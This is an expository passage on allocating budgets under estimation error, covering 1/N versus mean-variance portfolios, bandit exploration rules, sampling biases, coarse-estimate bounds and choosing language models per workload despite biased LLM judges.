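*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009), the published version of *1/N*, tested the mean-variance rule and its extensions against the equal split, comparing 14 models on seven datasets of monthly returns. The datasets included US sectors and industries, international stock indexes, and portfolios of US stocks grouped by company size and by the ratio of book value to market value. Each month, a model estimated any inputs it needed from the previous 120 months and chose each asset's share of the portfolio, and the researchers recorded the next month's return.

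None of the 14 models was consistently better than the equal split on any of three measures: the Sharpe ratio, the certainty-equivalent return (the riskless return an investor would accept in place of the portfolio), and turnover (the proportion of the money that a strategy moves each month).

The 2006 draft gives monthly Sharpe ratios for the plain mean-variance rule:

| Dataset | Mean-variance, fitted to the whole period | Mean-variance, using past data only | Equal split |
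|---|---|---|---|
| US sectors | 0.385 | 0.079 | 0.188 |
| International indexes | 0.209 | −0.072 | 0.128 |
| US stocks by size and book-to-market, with four factors | 0.536 | −0.003 | 0.175 |

DeMiguel and colleagues attribute the drop between the first and second columns to estimation error. But the first column is inflated, because the rule was scored on the same returns used to set its shares. The comparison between the second and third columns doesn't have this problem, and the equal split scores higher every time.

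The plain rule often produced absurd shares. In the industry dataset, they ranged from −3,797,409% to +969,094%. Rescaling contributes to such figures because, when large positive and negative amounts nearly cancel, dividing them by their small sum inflates every share.

Models designed to handle estimation error did better than the plain mean-variance rule but rarely beat the equal split. In the draft's comparison of certainty-equivalent returns, only two results beat the equal split by a statistically significant margin. Both came from models that ruled out negative shares, tested on the same dataset. Models that ignored estimated returns and only minimised variance had some of the highest Sharpe ratios.

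### How much data would be enough?

DeMiguel and colleagues estimated that the mean-variance rule would need around 3,000 months of data to beat the equal split with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50. If the covariances are known, the break-even point is

T = N / (θ² − θₑ²),

where θₑ is the Sharpe ratio of the equal split. The formula favours the equal split a little, since it assumes that the investor already knows the best total amount to put into it.

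The answer depends heavily on how much there is to gain. These are the draft's figures for 50 assets, next to the values from the formula:

| Monthly Sharpe ratio of best split and equal split | Months needed, covariances known | Months needed, both estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 and 0.12 | 6,173 | more than 6,000 |
| 0.15 and 0.08 | 3,106 | more than 3,200 |
| 0.20 and 0.10 | 1,667 | about 2,000 |
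| 0.40 and 0.20 | 417 | about 600 |

The figure of 6,000 months comes from the top row, which DeMiguel and colleagues matched to the US stock market. It became a popular illustration of the power of simple rules. In *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, Collins quotes a retelling in which investors can switch to the mean-variance rule in the year 2500, and remarks that the academic record is messier.

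A very long required sample can also mean that the equal split is already nearly optimal. In one of the draft's simulated markets with 50 assets, the mean-variance rule would need 158,043 months of data to beat the equal split. The best possible Sharpe ratio in that market is 0.1477 and the equal split reaches 0.1466, so perfect knowledge would improve it by less than 1%. When the researchers made the assets' individual returns much more variable, the Sharpe ratio of an equal split of ten assets fell to 0.0842, and the mean-variance rule overtook it with 360 months of data.

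### The replies

Kritzman, Page and Turkington (*In Defense of Optimization*, 2010) attributed optimised portfolios' poor results against the equal split to the short rolling samples used to estimate expected returns. They argued that optimised portfolios usually beat the equal split when expected returns come from longer histories, or even from simple but plausible assumptions.

Kirby and Ostdiek (2012), in *It's All in the Timing*, argued that the research design favoured the equal split because it tested portfolios with high estimation risk and extreme turnover. In their own tests, mean-variance portfolios often beat the equal split, although trading costs could cancel the advantage. They proposed two low-turnover rules, one based on volatility and one on the ratio of reward to risk, and reported that both beat the equal split even when trading was expensive. *Mitigating estimation risk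 in asset allocation* makes a related case for rules that use each asset's variance and ignore correlations.

Neither reply supports using the plain mean-variance rule with averages estimated from a short sample. In *Quantitative portfolio selection*, Meade, Beasley and Adcock (2019) reviewed eleven empirical comparisons of portfolio methods and also found little support for it, but the evidence on the equal split was mixed.

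The equal split also has a theoretical justification. In *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)*, Noguer i Alonso (2026) proves that it has the highest possible Sharpe ratio only if each option's value is proportional to the sum of its covariances with all the options, itself included. This condition will almost never hold exactly, but for small departures from it, the loss grows with the square of the departure, so halving the departure cuts the loss to a quarter. His summary, "never optimal, rarely costly", is too generous when the options differ a lot.

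Noguer i Alonso also shows that the equal split is the best choice for an agent that knows nothing to distinguish one task from another. For such an agent, relabelling the tasks doesn't change how good it expects a split to be. Averaging an uneven split with all its relabelled versions gives the equal split, and under a variance penalty the average is at least as good as the splits being averaged. The same argument works when returns diminish. Once the agent has even weak evidence that the tasks differ, the equal split ignores useful information.

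### What carries over to an agent's tasks

An agent can't give a task fewer than zero tokens, so it can't reproduce the worst results in the stock data. The 635/−535 split would become 100/0. For two equally good tasks with a correlation of 0.9, moving from an even split to 100/0 raises the variance only from 0.95 to 1. But a small error may still make the agent drop a task completely. A later section covers how a ban on negative shares affects the estimates.

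The portfolio formula also assumes that twice the money yields twice the return. An agent usually gets less from each further token, which makes the split more stable. Suppose an amount w spent on a task yields μw − (δ/2)w², where δ measures how quickly the returns diminish. The solution becomes

w = (γΣ + δI)⁻¹μ,

where I is the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With γ and δ both equal to 1, the estimates of 1.1 and 1.0 that produced a 95/5 split now produce 56/44. The square-root curve from the first section gives 55/45 with no variance penalty at all. Diminishing returns make it costly to pile budget onto one of two similar tasks, while the variance penalty barely discourages it.

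The shortage of data is usually worse for an agent than for an investor. An agent choosing among ten tasks must estimate 55 variances and covariances, and the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse unless there are more rounds than tasks. If the agent has only five past runs of each task, it can't apply the formula directly to its estimates. It may do better to infer correlations from causes, such as two tasks relying on the same tool, than to calculate them from so few runs. Tasks with rare but very large payoffs need still more data. Hu (2026), in *Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection*, shows that the sampling error of the solution depends on the first four moments of the results, including skewness and tail weight, although the rule uses only means and covariances.

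The more the tasks differ in value, the shorter the record needed for the estimates to beat an equal split. For ten uncorrelated tasks with variance 1, five worth 0.6 and five worth 0.4, the break-even formula gives 100 rounds. If the values are 0.9 and 0.1 instead, seven rounds are enough.

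## When do allocation rules give too little to uncertain options?

An option with a short record can lose its share of the budget for three reasons. The allocation rule may treat doubt about the option's value as a risk to avoid, or it may ignore what the agent would learn from a trial. The agent may also stop testing the option after a bad start and never discover that the start was unlucky. Each can be a mistake or a sensible precaution.

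Suppose an agent knows that option A yields 5 per unit of budget. Option B also yields a fixed amount per unit, but the agent doesn't know how much. Its posterior for B's yield has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 4, all of which is estimation uncertainty.

### Doubt counted as risk

A risk-neutral agent, which cares only about the expected total, puts its whole budget into B. An agent that follows the mean-variance rule with γ = 1 chooses B's share w to maximise

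5(1 − w) + 6w − ½ × 16w².

The best share for B is its extra value divided by its variance, or 1/16. The agent then expects 5.06 per unit of budget instead of 6. B would get the whole budget only if γ were 1/16 or less.

Investors traditionally made this calculation as if their estimates were the true values, as Klein and Bawa pointed out in *The Effect of Estimation Risk on Optimal Portfolio Choice under Uncertainty* (1975). They treated the problem at length in *The effect of estimation risk on optimal portfolio choice* (1976). *The Effect of Limited Information and Estimation Risk on Optimal Portfolio Diversification* (Klein and Bawa, 1977) shows that, for normally distributed returns and a broad family of priors, ordinary mean-variance analysis still finds the portfolios worth considering, but estimation uncertainty changes which of them the investor should hold.

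Accounting for estimation uncertainty often changes the allocation only slightly. If an agent knows the covariances and has observed every option in the same T rounds, estimation uncertainty multiplies all variances and covariances by 1 + 1/T. The agent then spends 17% less in total after five rounds and 2% less after sixty, but the proportions between the options stay the same. The proportions change when the agent has seen more results from some options than from others. For example, if two uncorrelated options have the same estimated value and outcome variance, but the agent has seen 100 results from one and two from the other, the first gets 60% and the second 40%. The 1/16 in the example is extreme because A has no uncertainty and B has a lot.

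For a risk-averse agent that makes a single decision, Klein and Bawa's approach is right. There is a 40% chance that B is worth less than 5, and the loss is the same whether bad luck or a bad estimate caused it. Over many tries at the same task, good and bad luck tend to cancel, but an error in the task's estimated value affects every try.

The penalty is harder to defend when the budget covers many separate decisions. Suppose a company runs 100 agents, each choosing between A and its own independent option B. If all of them choose B, the expected total is 600 with a standard deviation of 40, and the chance of getting less than the 500 that A would yield is only 0.6%. A rule that penalises each agent's variance separately still gives each B only a 1/16 share. With the same γ, a penalty on the variance of the average result would give B everything. This only works if the errors are independent.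 If all 100 agents rely on the same mistaken forecast, the chance of falling short of 500 is still 40%.

The agent has also already allowed for some of its doubt, because 6 is a posterior mean rather than a raw estimate. Cutting B's share further is justified only if variation in the result is itself harmful.

### What a trial is worth

Now suppose the agent makes the same choice ten times, and a single try reveals B's value. Choosing A every time yields 50 and choosing B every time yields 60 on average. A better plan is to try B once and then keep whichever option is better. If B has posterior mean m and standard deviation σ, and A is worth a, the expected value of the better option is

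a + (m − a)Φ(z) + σφ(z), with z = (m − a)/σ,

where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z and φ is its density at z. This comes to 7.145 here, so the plan yields 6 + 9 × 7.145, or about 70.3. The extra 10.3 over always choosing B is the *value of information*, the expected gain in later decisions from learning more about an option.

The plan can be worthwhile even when B looks worse than A:

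| B's posterior mean (standard deviation 4) | Always A | Always B | Try B once, then keep the better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50 | 60 | 70.3 |
| 4 | 50 | 40 | 59.3 |
| 2 | 50 | 20 | 51.7 |
| 1 | 50 | 10 | 49.0 |

In the second row, an agent that funds the highest posterior mean never tries B and forgoes 9.3. It gives B too little because it treats every round as the last, not because it is averse to risk. With ten rounds, B is worth trying if its posterior mean is above about 1.4.

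The gain comes from B's uncertainty, which the mean-variance rule penalises. If B had a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, trying it first would yield 49.7, slightly less than choosing A throughout. With a standard deviation of 4, B is more likely to be far better than A, and if it turns out far worse, the agent loses only one round.

This doesn't always matter. If 1/16 of the budget revealed B's value, a mean-variance agent would learn as much in the first round as one that put everything into B, and would end up with 69.4 instead of 70.3. But many tasks yield nothing until the agent has spent some minimum amount. An agent that spends a sixteenth of the tokens a programming job needs will probably have no working program, and may not know whether more tokens would have helped.

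A trial is less informative when outcomes vary. If B's results also varied between tries with a standard deviation of 4, an agent that tried B once and then committed to the better-looking option would expect 66.3.

### How exploration rules price a trial

Choosing repeatedly among options with unknown values is called a bandit problem. An agent can calculate the best plan for a small bandit problem, but for larger ones it usually relies on a simpler rule that gives uncertain options an advantage.

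*Upper-confidence rules* add a bonus for uncertainty to each option's estimate and pick the option with the highest total. In lil' UCB, one of the rules in Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, halving an option's bonus takes about four times as many tries. The bonus should be larger when the agent has longer to use what it learns. In the A/B example, the break-even bonus for B is zero with one round left, 0.28 standard deviations with two, 0.9 with ten and 1.7 with a hundred. A rule with a fixed bonus of one standard deviation would try B too readily when few rounds are left and not readily enough when many are left.

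*Thompson sampling* draws one plausible value for each option from the agent's current beliefs and picks the option with the highest draw. A's draw is always 5. B's draw exceeds 5 about 60% of the time, so the agent has about a 60% chance of trying B in each round until it has tried it. Its expected total over ten rounds is 68.9, only 1.4 less than if it tried B immediately. But the rule doesn't account for the number of rounds left. If B were still untried with one round left, the agent would choose A about 40% of the time, even though B has the higher expected value and there would be no later round in which to use the information.

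The *knowledge gradient* measures the value of a trial directly, as the expected highest posterior mean after the trial minus the highest posterior mean now. For B, which has a mean of 4, this is 6.145 − 5 = 1.145. If the agent also keeps what the trial yields, it can score each option by its posterior mean plus the knowledge gradient times the number of later rounds. B scores 4 + 9 × 1.145 = 14.3, and A scores 5 because there is nothing to learn about it.

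The rule can undervalue a test when a single result is too noisy to change the decision. Suppose B has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, and the noise in each test result has a standard deviation of 4. One test raises the expected value of the next choice by only about a millionth, because one result would almost never make B look better than A. A hundred tests together raise it by 0.067, but an agent that considers only one test at a time might never begin testing B.

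All these rules eventually drop an option that performs badly, and so does the optimal rule. The Gittins index gives the optimal order of trials in a standard form of the problem, where the agent funds one option at a time and values later results less than earlier ones. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) shows that an agent using this index to choose between a safe option and an uncertain one stops experimenting only after a bad outcome. Even an optimal rule will therefore abandon some good options after bad luck, because testing them until no doubt remained would use too much of the budget.

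### Dropped after a bad start

When an agent learns only from the options it chooses, it stops using the options it underestimates, so those estimates stay too low. It corrects overestimates because it keeps using those options and sees their actual results. Denrell and March (2001) described this *hot stove effect* in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* and showed that such learning is biased against both risky and novel alternatives.

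Suppose an agent has a tool that works half the time. The agent tries a new tool three times and drops it unless it succeeds at least twice. If the new tool's true success rate is 60%, the agent drops it 35% of the time and permanently loses the benefit. If the true rate is 40%, the agent keeps it 35% of the time but will discover the mistake through further use.

Denrell and March found that slower or less precise adaptation reduces the bias but keeps the agent longer with poor options. If the agent makes ten tries and drops the new tool only if fewer than five succeed, it wrongly drops the 60% tool only 17% of the time. But it also makes seven more tries with the 40% tool, which produce on average 0.7 fewer successes than the old tool would.

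The bias can appear even when the agent doesn't completely abandon an option. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner that observes two results from a distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If their average is positive, it collects ten more, and otherwise only one more. The average of all its results has an expected value of −0.141 and is negative 58.7% of the time. This happens because an early average of +1 shrinks to an expected 1/6 after ten more results, while an early average of −1 shrinks only to an expected −2/3 after one more.

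The bias reverses if bad results lead to more testing. An agent that reruns failures many times but accepts early successes after one run will tend to overestimate its options.

Bayesian updating removes the bias only from the average belief. Denrell proves that the beliefs of Bayesian learners average out to the prior mean no matter how their sample sizes depend on earlier results. But when good early results lead to larger samples and everything is normally distributed, most learners end up with a belief below that mean, balanced by a minority with much higher beliefs.

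Nie and colleagues prove that when a rule chooses among many options and meets two conditions, every option's average result is too low in expectation after a fixed number of rounds. The exception is an option whose number of tries doesn't depend on the results. First, if the rule picks an option with a given average, it must also pick that option when the average is higher and everything else is the same. Second, when the rule passes over an option, that option's results must not affect which of the others it picks. The conditions hold for lil' UCB, for the greedy rule, which always picks the highest average so far, and for ε-greedy, which does the same except for an occasional random choice. Nie and colleagues extend the result to Thompson sampling.

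In their simulations with five options and 40 rounds, the bias was −0.37 standard deviations of a single result under the greedy rule, −0.35 under lil' UCB and −0.27 under ε-greedy with a random choice 10% of the time. The rules differ more over long runs. Under ε-greedy, the bias practically disappears because random choices keep producing results from neglected options. Under the greedy rule, it was still −0.21 after 1,000 rounds, and the agent can keep choosing a worse option indefinitely. Under lil' UCB, the best option's estimate soon recovers. Inferior options may remain underestimated, but this does little harm to the allocation because they are in fact worse.

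An agent can get unbiased estimates by drawing a second result whenever it tries an option and using only the second results for estimation. With the greedy rule in short runs, this raised the mean squared error by 7% to 11%. It also corrects only the agent's report of each option's value. The agent still uses the first results to choose which option to try next, so it continues to neglect an option whose early results were unlucky.

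### Which error wins?

An earlier section showed that noisy options win too often when an agent picks the highest estimate. This can hold in the same data as Nie and colleagues' result, although the two seem to conflict. The option that leads at the end of a run probably has an average above its true value. But the leader varies from run to run, and any particular option's average is too low on average across runs.

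Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, separate three sources of bias. Sampling an option more when it does well biases its average downwards. Stopping sooner when results are good, or choosing which option to report because it did well, biases the average upwards. When an agent does all three, the net bias can be upwards or downwards.

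The stopping rule can also bias estimates by a large amount. If an agent retries a task until it succeeds and then divides successes by attempts, its estimate for a task with a true success rate of 50% will average 69%. Shin and colleagues prove that lil' UCB with its usual stopping rule overestimates the option it finally selects, even though its sampling biases estimates downward.

| How the agent collects and uses results | Usual error | Effect on uncertain options |
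|---|---|---|
| Tests every option equally, then funds the highest average | Chosen option overestimated | Noisy options win too often |
| Keeps returning to the best average for a fixed number of rounds | Each option underestimated on average | Good options with an unlucky start lose out |
| Retries a task until it succeeds | Success rate overestimated | Unreliable tasks get too much |
| Samples, stops and selects according to good results | Either direction | Depends on which effect is stronger |

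Whether neglecting an uncertain option is worse than over-selecting it depends mostly on whether the agent gets to choose again. In a long series with feedback only on what the agent chose, neglect is the worse mistake. Suppose the exact box of 50 coins from the earlier example sits next to a box with an unreliable label, and both are refilled after each round. If the second box holds 45 coins, its label is above 50 about 26% of the time. A chooser who follows the labels then opens it, loses 5 coins, and avoids it from the next round on. If the second box holds 55 coins, its label is below 50 equally often. The chooser then never opens it and loses 5 coins in every round, or 50 over ten rounds. In a one-off choice, either mistake loses 5 coins, and with many noisy options over-selection is the bigger problem.

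### When caution is right

Information has no value if the agent can't act on it. In a one-off decision, or in the last round of a long job, a risk-neutral agent should fund the option with the highest posterior mean. But an agent that needs at least 5 to finish this one job should choose A, even though B has the higher mean.

A trial can also do lasting damage. Suppose there is a 6.7% chance that B's value is below zero, and that trying B in that case also destroys a customer's data. Without that damage, trying B first gains 20.3 more on average than choosing A for all ten rounds, so the trial loses on average if the data are worth more than about 300. That threshold depends on the probability of a very bad outcome, which is usually what the agent knows least about. If the agent can run the trial on a copy of the data, most of this objection disappears.

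Finally, most untested options may be poor. *Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026) contains six research campaigns in which AI agents order laboratory measurements on a fixed budget, with results drawn mostly from published experiments. In one, only 14 of the 736 catalysts are good enough to count, and the agent can test 60, so random testing would find about one. In another, which looks for variants of a protein that detect lead, 30 random orders find three good variants, and orders spread evenly over the possibilities find none. A reference strategy that starts with the changes the catalogue combines most often, then concentrates on what works, finds 24. A bonus for uncertainty helps in such a pool only if the prior reflects how rare good options are.

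Concentrating on what works can also leave an agent worse at ranking options it hasn't tested. In a campaign on metal oxides, the agent has to find good compositions and also rank compositions it was never allowed to test. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, a model trained on greedily chosen measurements scored 0.407, and one trained on evenly spread measurements scored 0.497. But an agent that spread its measurements evenly found only about a third of the good compositions the campaign required.

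### A scheduler that pays for learning

Wen and Liu also propose a scheduler for a future version of the benchmark that uses a physical laboratory. The laboratory won't have enough capacity to test every AI agent fully. The options are the agents, and an agent's true value is its chance of passing a campaign with a full budget. Wen and Liu have not yet evaluated the scheduler, so it is only an example of a design.

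The starting estimates come from each agent's runs on recorded data, adjusted towards its results on other campaigns. If the adjustment counts as two extra runs and the agent passes half its runs on other campaigns, an agent that failed all three of its runs on a campaign starts at 20% instead of 0%. The scheduler gives these records little weight, so live results can soon change the estimates.

In each round, it first gives full quotas to agents whose estimated pass rate is above a set threshold, starting with the highest. It then hands out the remaining measurements one at a time, each to the agent for which it most increases

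E[highest estimated pass rate after the round] − highest estimated pass rate now.

This is the knowledge gradient again. An agent with a mediocre estimate can be worth measuring if new results might show that it is the best, but there is no reason to measure an agent whose results could not change the recommendation.

Only the measurements left over after the full quotas are available for learning about uncertain agents. If the laboratory can make 100 measurements per round and a full quota is 48, two agents above the threshold use 96, which leaves four for all the others. The scheduler also values those measurements one at a time, so it may assign almost no value to any of them, even where a few dozen for one agent would be informative. An agent with a quota of zero produces no new results, so a poor starting record could keep it out for the whole evaluation. To prevent this, the laboratory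 would have to set aside capacity for uncertain agents before it assigns the full quotas.

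## How accurate do the estimates have to be?

Improving estimates also uses tokens, so an agent should stop measuring once greater accuracy would no longer improve the allocation. That point can come early because an error changes the selection only if it moves an option across the funding cut-off, and the options most likely to cross are worth about as much as the ones they replace.

Suppose an agent can fund five of ten tasks whose true success rates are 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%. The best five yield 3.75 successes on average. If the agent estimates the top task at 70% instead of 95%, it still funds the same five. If it estimates the 45% task at 51% and the 55% task at 49%, it funds the 45% task instead of the 55% one, but the average falls only to 3.65, a loss of 2.7%.

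If no estimate is off by more than ε, the option with the highest estimate is worth at most 2ε less than the best option, however the values are arranged. The worst case is an overestimate of ε for the chosen option and an underestimate of ε for the best one. *Quality-Constrained Routing over a Fixed Pool of Quantized Mixture-of-Experts Instances* (2026) proves a bound of this kind for a system that routes requests among compressed versions of a language model. When an agent selects many options at once, the bound is usually far larger than the actual loss.

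### Why coarse estimates can be enough

Casacuberta and Hardt study allocations that choose K of M groups, each with a true value between 0 and 1. They call an allocation (1 − ε)-optimal if it has a total value of at least (1 − ε) times the best possible total, so ε = 0.01 allows a loss of 1%.

Suppose every estimate is within ρ of the true value. The agent's cut-off, the Kth-highest estimate, is then within ρ of the true cut-off. The agent therefore funds every option more than 2ρ above the true cut-off and no option more than 2ρ below it. It can wrongly fund or reject only the options in between, and each wrong swap lowers the total true value by at most 4ρ.

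If the true values are spread fairly evenly, the number of options in that band is also proportional to ρ. The total loss is the number of wrong swaps times the loss from each, so it is proportional to ρ². To keep the total loss below ε, the agent needs estimates with errors of order √ε. For a loss of 1%, that means errors of around 0.1 rather than 0.01.

The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. Estimating averages across M groups to an accuracy of √ε therefore takes on the order of M/ε samples in total, while an accuracy of ε takes M/ε². At ε = 0.01, up to constants, that is 100 samples per group for an accuracy of 0.1 and 10,000 for an accuracy of 0.01. For a task that succeeds half the time, the success rate estimated from 100 tries is within 10 percentage points of the true rate about 95% of the time.

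The constants in the bounds are large, so guaranteeing a small loss takes many samples. For 100 groups with evenly spread values, half of them funded, Casacuberta and Hardt's formulas require about 8,800 samples per group to be 95% sure of losing no more than 1%, compared with about 660,000 under the standard argument.

The average loss is much smaller than the guaranteed maximum. If the errors are normal with standard deviation s, the agent misplaces an option at distance d from the cut-off with probability Φ(−d/s), and doing so costs d. With values spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average loss per option is

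2 ∫ d Φ(−d/s) dd = s²/2, with d running from 0 upwards.

When half the tasks are funded, the best possible total is 0.375 per task. About 33 tries per task keep the average loss to 1% of that total, even though each estimate has a standard error of nearly 9 points and about 7% of the funded tasks are the wrong ones. The loss depends on how large the noise is relative to the spread of the true success rates. If they all lay between 40% and 60%, keeping the loss to 1% would take about 230 tries per task.

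Casacuberta and Hardt also prove that estimating every value to within ε takes on the order of M/ε² samples, even when the values are evenly spread. An agent can therefore have enough data to choose well but too little to predict what each choice will yield.

### When coarse estimates fail

The result depends on a smoothness condition that Casacuberta and Hardt call ρ-regularity. For any interval of length 2ρ or more, the share of options whose true values fall inside must be at most a constant times the interval's length. This condition keeps options from crowding together near the cut-off.

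In the paper's example of failure, half the options have a success rate of ½ − 2ε and half have a rate of ½ + 2ε. With ε = 0.01, these rates are 48% and 52%. An agent that chose tasks at random would average 50%, which is 3.8% below the best possible result. If the agent tries each task 100 times and uses the results to choose which half to fund, about 66% of the funded tasks come from the better group, and the average is still 2.6% below the best possible. Reducing that loss to 1% takes about 800 tries per task.

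Allocation is difficult when the gap between success rates is wide enough to matter but narrow compared with the noise. Crowding alone doesn't cause the problem, because if the two groups had success rates of 49.9% and 50.1%, a random choice would lose only 0.2%. The loss is limited even in the difficult case. In Casacuberta and Hardt's example, random choice loses about 4ε, and funding 3% more options at random would bring the total back to within 1% of the original target.

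An agent can check for crowding without knowing the true values. It counts the options whose estimates lie between 2ρ below and 4ρ above the estimated cut-off. This count is an upper limit on the number of options whose true values lie in the sensitive range, from the true cut-off to 2ρ above it. Casacuberta and Hardt use such counts and the estimates to calculate an upper limit on the loss. If the limit on the loss is below ε, the allocation is good enough. If it is above ε, the allocation may still be good enough, but the agent can't be sure and may want to collect more samples. It could also fund slightly more or fewer options, so that few options lie near the cut-off.

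The method samples every group equally in a single round, because most trials work that way. An agent that can test in stages may need fewer samples, since it can stop testing options once they are clearly above or below the cut-off.

### The five trials

Casacuberta and Hardt tested the method on data from five randomised trials.

| Trial | People | Treatment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee schools | 3,712 | Small classes | Kindergarten test scores |
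| Very poor households in India | 864 | One-time capital grant | Household spending |
| US National Supported Work programme | 722 | Job training | Earnings in 1978 |
| Chronic headache | 301 | Acupuncture | Headache severity after a year |
| Sore throat after surgery | 233 | Licorice gargle | Throat pain after four hours |

They grouped the people in each trial in several ways, such as by school, age or initial poverty. They treated each group's measured effect as its true value and rescaled these values to run from 0 to 1. Each simulated sample from a group was a success with probability equal to that group's value. For 30 groups and a permitted loss of 1%, the method used about 710 samples per group.

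The simulation covered permitted losses from 0.1% to 20% and every possible number of funded groups, with 50 runs for each setting. On average, the allocation missed its target for fewer than 5% of the budgets. When it missed, funding one more group always made up the shortfall.

This is good evidence that the method works when the values are spread out and the samples are unbiased, but weaker evidence that real values are spread out. Dividing the throat-pain trial into 19 groups leaves only about 12 patients in each, so chance differences would spread out the measured effects even if the gargle worked equally well for everyone. The simulated samples may also be less noisy than real ones. A single pass-or-fail result has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, half the range of the group values, whereas people's earnings or test scores may vary far more than the treatment effects differ between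 groups.

Other work on allocating aid also finds that more precision is not always worth having. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) summarises an earlier model by Shirali and colleagues, in which targeting individuals does better than targeting whole units only when inequality between units is low and the budget is high. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025) shows that delaying aid to get better predictions can reduce the aid's total benefit when inequality or the budget is high.

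### Choosing a model for each kind of work

In *Which LLM for Which Work?*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) reach a much less reassuring conclusion. They consider a company with several workloads, or recurring kinds of work, such as writing code and answering support tickets. The company must assign one language model to each workload without exceeding a shared budget.

The *quality table* gives the average quality that each model (row) would deliver on each workload (column). If the company knew the table, finding the best assignment would be a routine knapsack problem. In practice it has to estimate the table from its logs, which can bias the estimates in two ways. A cheap model may look good because it received easier requests (selection bias). The recorded score may also differ systematically from what the company values. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists several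 such errors in language models used as judges, including sensitivity to prompt wording and answer order.

Suppose there are two equally large workloads, and the company can afford the strong model for both.

| | Coding | Email |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Cheap model | 0.70 | 0.85 |

If a judge adds 0.06 to every email score, the strong model still leads by 0.05 and the assignment doesn't change. If the judge instead adds 0.06 to all of the cheap model's scores, the cheap model appears to lead on email by 0.91 to 0.90. The company then assigns email to the cheap model, so average quality falls from 0.85 to 0.825 and part of the budget goes unspent.

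Khosravi and Huo prove this in general. Every assignment uses exactly one entry from each workload's column, so adding a constant to a column changes every assignment's total by the same amount. Only differences between the models' errors on the same workload can therefore affect the decision. Adding a constant to a model's row changes an assignment's total in proportion to the share of work it gives that model.

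A judge can also be inaccurate without favouring any model. Suppose it accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. On the coding workload, it would measure the expensive model's true success rate of 80% as 76% and the cheap model's 70% as 69%, which keeps the order right. If it instead accepts 50% of the cheap model's wrong answers, and its other rates stay the same, the cheap model's measured rate rises to 78% and the order reverses. For this reason, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* includes the judge's rates of correct and false acceptance in its quality estimates.

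### Testing whether the evidence settles the choice

Khosravi and Huo's test asks whether the same assignment would be best under every quality table that the evidence allows. This looks like an endless number of calculations, but two are enough:

1. Find the best assignment for the estimated table.
2. Build an *adverse table* by lowering every entry that this assignment uses to the bottom of its plausible range and raising every other entry to the top. Then find the best assignment again.

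If the first assignment is still the best under the adverse table, no other assignment within the budget is better under any plausible table, and Khosravi and Huo call the first assignment settled. One adverse table is enough because it puts the first assignment at the greatest possible disadvantage against all the alternatives at once.

If each entry in the example could be wrong by up to 0.02, the strong model would lead by 0.78 to 0.72 on coding and by 0.88 to 0.87 on email even if every error went against it, so the choice is settled. If each entry could be wrong by 0.03, the cheap model would lead on email by 0.88 to 0.87 in that worst case. The strong model would still lead on coding, so the company should look for better evidence about email.

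The CASE method repeats this test while collecting evidence. It draws random requests from a workload, runs them on a chosen model, and compares the new scores with the logged ones. It uses the average difference for each model to correct for selection bias. Where the two assignments disagree, CASE looks for the closest competing choice and collects its next evidence there. But the new scores come from the same judge, so they don't correct the judge's bias.

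### How much error the choice can stand

Khosravi and Huo used two benchmarks, LLMRouterBench and RouterBench, which record the scores of many models on the same prompts. They measured how much the judge's error could differ between models before the best assignment might change, using 30 random splits of the data and seven budgets. The table shows the results for four of the budgets.

| Budget as a multiple of the cheapest possible | Median tolerable error, LLMRouterBench | Cases tolerating 0.02, LLMRouterBench | Median tolerable error, RouterBench |
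|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.0456 | 21 of 30 | 0.0132 |
| 2 | 0.0179 | 14 of 30 | 0.0133 |
| 8 | 0.0026 | 0 of 30 | 0.0037 |
| 12 | 0.0045 | 3 of 30 | 0.0101 |

A tight budget rules out many assignments on price alone, leaving fewer alternatives that could turn out to be better. This explains the fall on LLMRouterBench from 0.0456 to 0.0026. RouterBench shows no clear trend.

Khosravi and Huo used KuaiRand, a log of clicks and likes from a video-recommendation service, to see how large the error is in practice. They treated clicks as the recorded score and likes as the outcome that matters. The error in the click score differed between options on the same workload by a median of 0.128. With an error that large, the evidence would settle only 1 of the 210 LLMRouterBench cases, compared with 65 if the error were 0.02.

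Clicks on videos may be a poor guide to the errors of language-model judges, but Khosravi and Huo found an even larger spread for one such judge, gpt-4o-mini. On LMArena, where people vote between answers from two models, the judge's error differed between models by a median of 0.336. When Khosravi and Huo swapped the order of the two answers, the judge changed its verdict in about a third of cases.

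But the test is much stricter than Casacuberta and Hardt's standard, because an assignment fails if any plausible table makes another assignment even slightly better. A median tolerable error of 0.0026 means that another assignment is usually almost as good, and choosing between the two may not matter much. The proportion of settled cases therefore doesn't show how much quality a company would lose.

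Khosravi and Huo measured that loss directly on LLMRouterBench, with a budget of eight times the lowest possible spend and a cap of $4,557 per million requests.

| Quality table | True quality achieved | Spending per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| Raw log | 0.4798 | $3,109 |
| Corrected for selection | 0.4924 | $3,850 |
| True outcomes | 0.5255 | $4,386 |

Choosing models from the raw log loses 8.7% of the best achievable quality, and the correction reduces that loss by only about a quarter, to 6.3%. The corrected table still leads to a different choice from the true table on 59% of workloads, but the loss is small by comparison, so many of the mistakes are between models of similar quality, as Casacuberta and Hardt's argument would suggest.

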